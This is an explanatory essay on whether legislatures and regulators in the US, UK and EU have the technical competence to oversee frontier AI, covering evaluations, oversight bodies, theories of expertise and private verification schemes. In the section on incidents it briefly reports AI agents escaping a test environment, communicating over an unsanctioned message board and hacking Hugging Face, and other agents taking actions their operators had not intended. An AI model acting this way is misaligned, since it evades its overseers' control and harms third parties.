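# Technical competence in legislatures and regulators overseeing frontier AI

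## What public bodies are asked to judge about advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. These models are programs that get their abilities from training on very large amounts of data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. One model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about viruses. The companies that train these models, called developers here, include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. They often find out what a new model can do only after they have trained it. They also increasingly offer models as agents, which use software tools and work through a task for hours or days with little human involvement.

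Legislatures and regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now have to make decisions about advanced AI. Some of these decisions depend on values, such as how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster medical research. Many also depend on technical evidence, where public bodies start at a disadvantage because developers employ most of the specialists and hold most of the relevant facts. For a public body, technical competence is the ability to understand, question and act on that evidence.

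### Evaluations and the questions they leave open

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. In a typical test of cyber ability, researchers give the model a range of hacking exercises, note how long a skilled person needs for each, and record which ones the model completes. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that, in such tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is roughly a fivefold increase each year.

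A government still has to decide what a model's test score means. A high score on a written test of laboratory biology does not by itself show that the model would help a novice build a weapon. Much of the work in making a weapon is practical, and the novice already has textbooks and a search engine, so the useful measure is how much further people get with the model than without it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because testers who prompt a model clumsily can miss abilities that a more patient user would find. Officials cannot avoid these questions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

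Officials also have to decide whether a developer's safety argument holds, meaning whether its test results support the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. The argument can fail if, for example, the tests missed the relevant danger or the safeguards in the finished product differ from those the testers examined. In October 2026, British MPs heard competing versions of this argument from witnesses who all knew more about the models than they did. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

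When an incident occurs, public bodies must also judge whether the failure is isolated or a sign of a wider fault. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of their test environment, communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the case in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked the minister whether developers were testing their models robustly enough before release. Three days later, Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself had all reported agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Similar behaviour at three organisations in one summer suggests a common cause, but a count of failures proves little on its own. Public bodies would also need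 the number of runs in which nothing went wrong and the logs that show what led up to each failure, both of which developers hold for commercial models.

Public bodies are also asked to judge which models deserve special treatment. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its cyber abilities. Whether a statute applies can also depend on technical facts. After the summer's incidents, Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The answer may depend on which model it was, where it was running and whether its developer had already put it on the market.

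### How much competence each public role demands

Public bodies meet these questions in different roles, and some roles need far more technical skill than others.

Writing general law requires the least technical competence. A legislator can decide that developers must report incidents, or pay for the damage they cause, without being able to interpret an evaluation. The statutory duty on developers to prevent harm that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is such a law. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the White House's AI task force, is wary of legislating early. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once because it would "assume a static set of knowledge". This objection applies most to statutes that fix technical details. A general duty becomes outdated more slowly,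 but whoever enforces it has to work out the details.

Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test score corresponds to that level of risk. The first decision is political, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The second is technical, and someone has to choose the test, justify the score and revise both as models improve.

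Officials who approve or restrict a release must judge one particular model, usually against a deadline, and a mistake in either direction is harmful. If they let a dangerous model through, they may not be able to undo the decision, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), since anyone can then copy them. Blocking a safe model deprives hospitals and businesses of a useful tool. The time to assess a model can be short. Under the voluntary framework in Trump's order, for example, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or pre-clearance for new models.

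Incident investigators have an even harder job because they have no agreed test to apply. They must reconstruct what an agent did from its records, work out whether its training, its instructions or the barriers around it caused the incident, and judge whether other models have the same fault. Some proposals go further and would have a government or an international body direct the most powerful AI systems itself, modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. That body would need competence close to a developer's, and would need it every day, not only when a case came up.

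This ordering is rough. A detailed statute can call for more skill than a simple incident does.

### The main bodies and their powers

Six public bodies come up repeatedly in debates about frontier AI, and several have recently changed their name, powers or place in government. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office because the government broke up its former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2026.

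Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and is now called CAISSI. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST is the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply that the centre deals only with machines beyond human ability.

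The same term appears in the name of the White House AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, and one of its vice chairs is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

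Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The Office can demand technical documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model.

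The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Type of body | Legal powers over developers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Federal legislature | Can pass binding law and compel testimony and documents by subpoena | Makes federal law, controls spending and oversees the executive branch |
| UK Parliament | National legislature | Can pass binding law; its committees can summon witnesses and papers | Makes law and holds ministers to account |
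| UK AISI | Research directorate in the Cabinet Office | None; relies on voluntary cooperation | Tests frontier models before and after release and advises government |
| CAISSI | Centre within NIST, in the US Commerce Department | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and helps industry write voluntary standards |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict or recall them; the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
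| Super Intelligence Force | White House task force of senior officials | None of its own; developers' pledges to it are voluntary | Recommends AI policy to the president |

Of the four non-legislative bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. The American arrangements can still have broad reach while developers cooperate. According to Curi, the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In December 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies had made voluntary pledges with agreed dates for hiring outside auditors and setting internal safety standards.

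### Expertise, information and authority

People who say that governments cannot keep up with AI may mean any of three problems, which often occur together but can each occur alone.

An expertise gap is a public body's shortage of people able to understand and question technical evidence. Narayan's figure on cyber tasks illustrates this. UK AISI had published the finding, the minister had put it before Parliament, and Parliament has the power to legislate. A member without technical training or advice would still struggle to judge whether the exercises resemble an attack on a real hospital network, where defenders fight back, or whether "reliably" means half the time or nearly always. Extra legal powers would not help that member, who needs someone able to explain the test.

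An information gap exists when a developer has facts about its model that the public body lacks, however skilled the body's staff. The EU AI Office faced one after the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reported that the Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Its staff could see that something was missing and had the power to ask for it, but they lacked the facts. However, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it does not, the Office has a problem of authority as well as information.

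An authority gap is a lack of legal power to demand information, require tests or act on the results. Suppose that UK AISI tests a new model with the developer's consent and concludes that the safeguards fail, but the developer disagrees and plans to release the model anyway. The institute has the experts and the evidence, but it cannot stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing this situation when it wrote that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. Most of the ten gaps that the committee identified in Britain's framework are missing powers or duties of this kind, such as a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a deployment. The government is still considering a reporting duty. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from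 the Cabinet Office, promised only to examine how serious incidents and near misses might be reported.

Fixing one gap can therefore leave the others open. Britain chose to hire technical staff, and UK AISI now has more than 100. Yet in 2024 Computer Weekly relayed reports that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, although developers had agreed to this at a summit the year before. Ministers later promised to give the institute a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps.

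The EU began with legal powers, and the worry there is that it lacks the experts to use them. Christoph warned before enforcement started that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess them was even smaller. A regulator can require a developer to hand over thousands of pages, but it still needs people who can find the flaws in them. Disclosure is also of limited use to a body with no power to act, which can learn exactly what is wrong with a model and still be unable to stop its release.

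Progress on one gap can make another easier to close. An official needs some expertise to know which documents to ask for, and developers have more reason to answer an expert's questions when the expert has legal backing. Much of the disagreement about public competence is therefore about where to start. One view is that governments should build their own expertise so that officials can test models and question developers directly. Another is that governments should only set goals and penalties, and leave technical judgement to developers and private verifiers. A third is that authority and political will have to come first, because expert findings change little where nobody has the power or the wish to act on them.

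## The case for experts inside government

People who want governments to build their own expertise usually start from three premises. The first is that overseeing frontier AI requires answers that the market will not supply. The second is that the people who already have many of the answers have a stake in how the public hears them. The third is that only specialists who work for the public can ask those people the right follow-up questions quickly enough to matter. If all three are true, a legislature or regulator needs its own technical staff, however good its outside advice.

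The view has supporters across American politics, although they want the experts for different purposes and may disagree about how much government should regulate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants a stronger CAISI, the centre since renamed CAISSI, so that officials can anticipate dangerous AI abilities. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, also favours more technical capacity in government. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes the case from the right, arguing partly that an office with foresight could remove regulations before they slow the industry down. In Congress, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write CAISI into law. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the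 committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported giving the centre more money than the bill does.

### The premises

IFP gives examples of questions that an overseer has to settle, such as how capable an openly published model can become before it poses an unacceptable biological risk, and whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden weaknesses an attacker could use later). A developer has good commercial reasons to measure how well its own model writes software, but much less reason to investigate whether a rival's free model would help a terrorist, because everyone benefits from the answer and nobody in particular will pay for it. Some answers also require classified information, and the America First Policy Institute argues that only the federal government can assess national-security abilities comprehensively.

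This premise is narrower than it first seems. IFP accepts that industry already excels at testing general abilities, and that researchers outside government can do much of the work on backdoors. The America First Policy Institute argues that a small office could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years in advance, and cites Epoch AI, which analyses trends in the field, as an example of such an office. But Epoch AI is a private research group that publishes its findings, so the example suggests that government lacked people to notice such work and act on it, not that nobody else would do it.

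The second premise is that developers keep much of their knowledge secret for competitive reasons. IFP describes the briefings that reach policymakers as infrequent, high-level and "sanitized". Even an accurate briefing can mislead officials, for example if a company runs forty tests and reports only the ten that went well.

Critics can answer that developers also have strong reasons to find dangers, because a disaster could ruin them, and that public employees have their own interests. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to test models for security risks and also act as a "front door" for companies that want help from the government. Staff with both jobs might hesitate to publish bad news about a company they are helping. The premise therefore gives officials a reason to want a second source of answers, but it does not guarantee that this source will be impartial.

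The third premise is that public employees are more independent and more readily available than consultants. A consultant may know what to ask but also hope to win a contract from the developer. A public employee answers to officials, can hold a security clearance and is available on the day a problem appears. Availability matters because politics moves faster than scientific agreement, as the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) observed in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Officials often have to decide which experts to believe while the experts are still arguing.

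Acting fast without understanding the problem has its own drawbacks. In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Officials who understand a fault are more likely to find a narrower remedy than a shutdown. But public employees are not the only people who could ask the necessary questions. A university researcher with a clearance and secure funding could ask them too, so a fair comparison would set public employees against well-placed outsiders rather than against having no experts.

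### How a novice can choose between experts

A government without its own experts must still decide which outside experts to believe. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree and the novice cannot judge the subject directly. Suppose a developer's scientist tells a parliamentary committee that a new model gives a beginner no meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus, and an outside biologist says it does. The members cannot assess the laboratory evidence themselves, but Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence they could use.

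The members could start with the arguments. Many of the claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can check them, but the members can still watch how each side answers the other. If the biologist objects that the company tested the model with its safeguards switched on, and the scientist never replies, that is some sign that the biologist has the better grasp of the issue. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and warns that mere polish can be mistaken for it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack the same skill. The committee also cannot tell whether the unanswered objection was fatal or trivial.

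Members could also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman uses probability to show why a simple count can mislead. Let H be the claim that the model is dangerous, and suppose that expert X believes H. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply this by a second ratio:

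P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

Suppose an expert would call a dangerous model dangerous 80% of the time and a safe one dangerous 20% of the time. The expert is then four times as likely to say "dangerous" when the model is dangerous, so hearing this moves a legislator from even odds to four to one that it is. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view through separate tests, the odds rise to sixteen to one. If the second expert simply repeats the first, the odds stay at four to one, because the second would agree whether or not the model is dangerous. Ten biologists who have all read the same evaluation may therefore add little evidence beyond what the person who ran it can provide.

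Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the committee would want to know how the ten biologists reached their view. Levy argues that outsiders can rarely judge this, because scientists in every field depend on one another and it takes inside knowledge to tell when they depend on one another too much.

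The third kind of evidence is what other specialists think of the two witnesses, including the qualifications institutions have given them. Members can use credentials to spot an impostor, but both witnesses in this dispute probably have good ones. If members ask other specialists to rate the witnesses, they face the same difficulty, because they must decide whose ratings to trust. In frontier AI, many of the people best able to rate a developer's scientist also work for a developer.

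Interests and biases are easier for a novice to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove distortion, but it is a good reason for the committee to ask whether the scientist owns shares in the developer. The members should ask the biologist a similar question, since a campaign group or a grant programme may favour alarming results. If both experts have something to gain, this evidence will not settle which of them to believe.

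Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. If the biologist predicts that users will get past a safeguard within a month, the committee can wait a month and see whether they do. The central claim, that a model could help to cause an epidemic, is much harder to check. Even if it is true, the model may never do so, and if officials restrict the model, they will not find out what would have happened otherwise. People who have been right about software safeguards may also still be wrong about viruses.

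The five kinds of evidence give the committee some help, but not much in the disputes where it needs help most. An expert on its staff could help more. Goldman distinguishes novices judging experts from experts judging other experts, who can compare the claims with what they already know. A biologist on the staff, for example, could read the study, see whom the company tested and ask for the missing results.

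However, Levy's criticism also applies to hiring. If it takes expertise to recognise an expert, ministers and committee chairs may choose advisers badly. The best reply draws on Goldman's point about track records. A minister who works with the same adviser for two years can see many small forecasts succeed or fail, whereas jurors hear an expert once and cannot investigate that person's past predictions. Officials can then ask advisers who have proved reliable to help choose others. This works only if advisers make checkable predictions and someone checks them.

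### Being able to do the work and being able to discuss it

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a serious technical conversation with people who contribute to it. Someone with interactional expertise in AI evaluation might not be able to build a good test but could find the weak point in someone else's.

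Collins acquired this kind of expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of a 2000 argument between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough, and that the extra length of the new four-kilometre detectors would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up the larger detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could produce noise the prototype had never shown, although he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

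An overseer of AI needs to be able to ask that kind of question. For example, a developer might test a model as a chatbot and then release it as an agent with access to a web browser and a company's files. An official with interactional expertise would ask whether the test result still applies. Such a question can expose a gap in an argument without showing that its conclusion is wrong. Collins found a gap in the LIGO argument, but the detectors did find gravitational waves in 2015. Somebody has to run another test to find out whether a gap in a safety argument matters, and that takes contributory expertise.

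A legislator's adviser can therefore do a great deal with interactional expertise alone. A body that tests models, such as UK AISI or its American counterpart, needs at least some people who can design and run evaluations themselves. Neither has to be able to train a frontier model. The people in charge of such a body can benefit from what Collins and Evans call "referred expertise", which comes from having done technical work in a related field. It helps managers understand the specialists' work even if they couldn't do it themselves. Eminence in a distant subject is much less useful. Collins and Evans treat scientists outside their own specialism as members of the public, so a prize-winning chemist has no special authority on whether an AI agent will obey its instructions.

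Overseers also have to learn from people other than developers. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from sheep farmers, who knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved on the hills. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needed to understand the other's expertise well enough to combine the two, and that the scientists should have done this. A public body assessing cyber risk is in a similar position when it listens to both a developer and a hospital's IT staff.

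This takes a long time to learn. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, but only after he had spent nearly a decade immersed in the field, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. An adviser does not need to reach that standard, but will need more than a few briefings before a hearing.

### Ageing knowledge, small teams and false assurance

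The most obvious objection is that knowledge of AI ages quickly. The America First Policy Institute itself says papers become obsolete soon after publication and a new best model appears every month. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise also decays without regular contact with practitioners, although they say this still needs testing. An adviser who left an AI developer three years ago may confidently ask about methods that developers no longer use.

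Supporters want to keep people moving in and out of government. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that CAISI should recruit specialists for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported. The America First Policy Institute proposes a part-time reserve whose members could keep their private jobs. Both ideas would bring in people with current knowledge, but also with recent or continuing ties to the companies they assess. IFP adds that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic in cybersecurity, where models are improving so fast that any fixed set of exercises will soon be too easy, though the skill of designing fair tests should stay useful for longer.

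A second objection is that a small public team cannot match a developer. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff when the America First Policy Institute said it had more missions than people. Evaluating models is also slow. IFP says evaluators have to try different tools and set-ups around a model to bring out its full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the problem was faulty.

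The reply is that an overseer does not have to repeat everything a developer does. Levy allows that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, and scientists who review papers for journals routinely judge experiments they could not have run. This is a good answer when the developer hands over all its evidence, but a reviewer cannot spot a test that the company left out of its report. The answer is also weaker when the public team is looking for dangers itself, since a small team that finds nothing may not have looked hard enough.

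Perhaps the most serious objection is that public experts may give false assurance. If government testers use the developer's own method on the version of the model that the developer chose to provide, they are likely to reach the same result whether or not the model is safe. By Goldman's reasoning about numbers, their agreement then adds almost no evidence, but ministers and the public will think they have heard two independent opinions. Caveats can also disappear as findings are passed on. Collins and Evans note that people outside a research field tend to be more certain about its findings than the researchers are, because they hear a simplified version. A tester's "we found no evidence of this danger in two weeks" can reach Parliament as "the government has checked it".

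Supporters can reply that having public testers is better than relying on the developer's assurance alone, but this is true only if the testers work differently enough from the developer to catch its mistakes. They would also need to publish what they tested, for how long and with what access, so that readers can see how much a clean result means.

### What would support or sink the case

The strongest evidence for having experts inside government would be cases where government testers found a serious danger that a developer had missed or played down, and the developer then changed the model or delayed its release. Evidence that specialist staff obtained information that non-specialists had not known to request would also help. Frequent agreement between government testers and developers would be much weaker evidence, unless they had used different methods.

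The case for hiring experts as permanent staff would weaken if outside auditors with the same access found just as many problems, because the third premise would then be false. It would weaken further if governments could not keep specialists long enough for them to become useful, or if ministers could suppress their findings. Hiring more experts would also do little good if nobody acted on the dangers expert staff had already identified.

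## The case for leaving technical judgement to developers and private verifiers

Two groups reject an assumption behind the case for public experts, that nobody outside government could do the job as well. Supporters of self-regulation would let developers write and enforce their own safety rules. Supporters of licensed verification would have public bodies decide what result they want, then license private organisations to check whether developers achieve it.

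### Why developers might police themselves

The argument for self-regulation starts from what Austrian-school economists such as Friedrich Hayek call the knowledge problem. The knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among many people, and no central authority can gather it all. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that an industry regulating itself also faces this problem, but less severely than a government does.

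Some of the relevant knowledge about AI is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. An engineer who has tested several models may sense that a strange score comes from a faulty test, yet be unable to give a regulator a rule for spotting one. Relevant knowledge also goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to laws and bills that identified the most advanced models by fixed technical thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers then began to make "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were among the most capable.

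Developers may also share more with one another than with the state. Ball argues that companies will share commercial secrets only with recipients they trust not to use the information against them, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, a private body through which developers already exchange safety information.

However, governments can sometimes write detailed technical rules quickly. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for chatbots under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of the models. A fixed list of questions is also much easier to write than a test of whether an agent will misbehave over several days of work.

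The main objection to self-regulation is conflict of interest. A developer that finds a danger in its own model may have to delay a release while its rivals go ahead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, describes a similar conflict in the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with its booking program. American knew the software better than any regulator could. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and the company's president told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for creating the system.

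Defenders can reply that a bad reputation loses developers sales. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries. Concern for reputation should discourage faults that customers notice, such as an agent losing a bank's money. It is less reliable when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen may still work well for the bank.

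Another reply is that an industry can police its members through a common body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for nearly 4,000 American securities firms. In 2015 it imposed $95.1 million in fines and ordered over $96 million in restitution, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, so the industry does not police itself alone. FINRA can also discipline one firm among thousands without much effect on its own position, whereas a similar body for frontier AI would have only a handful of members, each providing a large share of its budget.

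Pure self-regulation has lost support even among people who might benefit from it. Hadfield and Clark note that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, calling for mandatory third-party testing of the most advanced models, with power to block a release. OpenAI supported California's two auditing laws that September and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

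### What happens when only the industry understands the product

Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, built a formal model of this situation in *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power to regulate a firm. In a complex field, the firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency finds it very hard to develop its own expertise. It can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

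McCarty's main result is that, as policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. A much simpler calculation than McCarty's shows why this can happen even when the agency is honest. Suppose the agency wants a risk level of 0 and the firm wants a higher level, *b*. The agency measures its loss as the square of the distance from its target, and it has three options:

- write the rule without expertise, and lose σ² on average, where σ is the typical size of its mistakes
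- let the firm decide, and lose *b*²
- build its own expertise and write the rule correctly, at a cost of *c*

The agency will choose the option with the smallest loss. If *b* is 3, letting the firm decide means a loss of 9. In a simple field, where the agency's mistakes are typically 2 units, writing the rule without expertise means a loss of only 4, so the agency regulates. If complexity doubles the size of the mistakes, that loss rises to 16, and the agency does better by letting the firm decide unless it can acquire expertise at a loss of less than 9. But complexity also raises *c*, so the firm can get its way without bribing or even lobbying anyone.

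McCarty's model poses a problem for supporters of self-regulation. They assume that only developers really understand the product, but in the model, regulation drifts towards the developer's preferences when this is true. The model also poses a problem for anyone who wants a strict regulator with no knowledge of its own, because such a regulator may end up approving what the industry already does.

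McCarty also found that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use the results against it. For example, a developer that invents a better test for dangerous biological knowledge may give the regulator grounds to block its next model. A strict regulator could therefore leave everyone knowing less about the danger, while a friendly one could encourage more research but accept more risk than the public wants.

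These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of real agencies. The model assumes that an agency can learn only by watching the firm, which is too strong for frontier AI because UK AISI and its American counterpart run their own tests. The model still suggests that any source of knowledge outside the developer's control should weaken the developer's advantage. A private verifier could be such a source if it can run its own tests on the AI model.

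### Regulatory markets, step by step

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to create a market for the technical knowledge that regulating AI requires. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn goals such as safety into technical requirements, and that industry should not set those requirements alone because many of the choices are about values. People disagree much more about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program than they did in the 1830s about steam boilers, whose design engineers could settle because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. One international standard for managing AI has a business adopt objectives such as fairness and assess its own impacts, but leaves it to work out the technical detail.

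The proposal, first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), differs from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, decides what outcome the rules must achieve. Hadfield and Clark show how the proposal might work for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The government first sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest the principle that checks should give high confidence that attackers using the best known methods cannot get the model to increase terrorists' ability to produce certain toxins.

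Next, the government licenses several private verifiers, which Hadfield and Clark call private regulators. An expert group examines each applicant's methods, decides whether they satisfy the principle, and repeats the assessment as attacks and tests improve.

Every developer of frontier models must hire a licensed verifier by a fixed date and pay its fees. Developers can compare verifiers on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Every verifier must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence, which is meant to stop developers from shopping for leniency. Verifiers may write rules and monitor their clients, and they may collect fines if the government authorises it.

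The government then has to check the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking it could audit random samples of transactions to see how much money laundering a verifier's clients had let through. If a verifier passes an unsafe firm, the government can attach conditions to the verifier's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The case for this arrangement depends more on private investment than on higher salaries for engineers. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if governments could recruit top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of testing AI. Investors could fund several competing methods and accept that some would fail. Engineers who now work on safety for developers could leave to found verifiers, taking their knowledge with them.

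A verifier could also obtain licences in several countries, and each government would choose which verifiers to accept. A country that cannot afford many experts could then benefit from checks that a richer country had already paid for, provided those checks covered what the poorer country cares about.

### From proposals to statutes

Ball's scheme also uses licensed private bodies, but developers would choose whether to join. A public commission would license the bodies, and each body would set its own safety and security standards and audit its clients annually. In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for injury or damage) when a user misuses its model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, such as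 when a model escapes from an internal system.

Ball worries more about politics and money than about governments' ability to hire, and says that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able experts. Professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could lobby a single regulator to hold the technology back. Congress might also underfund the regulator, as it has underfunded the bureau that enforces controls on AI chip exports, even though those controls have support from both parties.

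An early version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's scheme. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The March 2025 text would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Legislators later weakened the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it.

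By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In August legislators deleted the commission and the state-written standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change but still called the bill premature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records.

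The final text of SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them, by January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but payment must not depend on the result. No company has to hire a verification organization, and an audit under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from checking companies' compliance with state law.

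This reverses part of Hadfield and Clark's division of labour, in which government would choose the goals and leave the methods to specialists. SB 813 sets no safety goal of its own, but a state agency has to judge which specialists are competent, a more technical task than setting goals.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. An audit can therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework even if the framework is weak.

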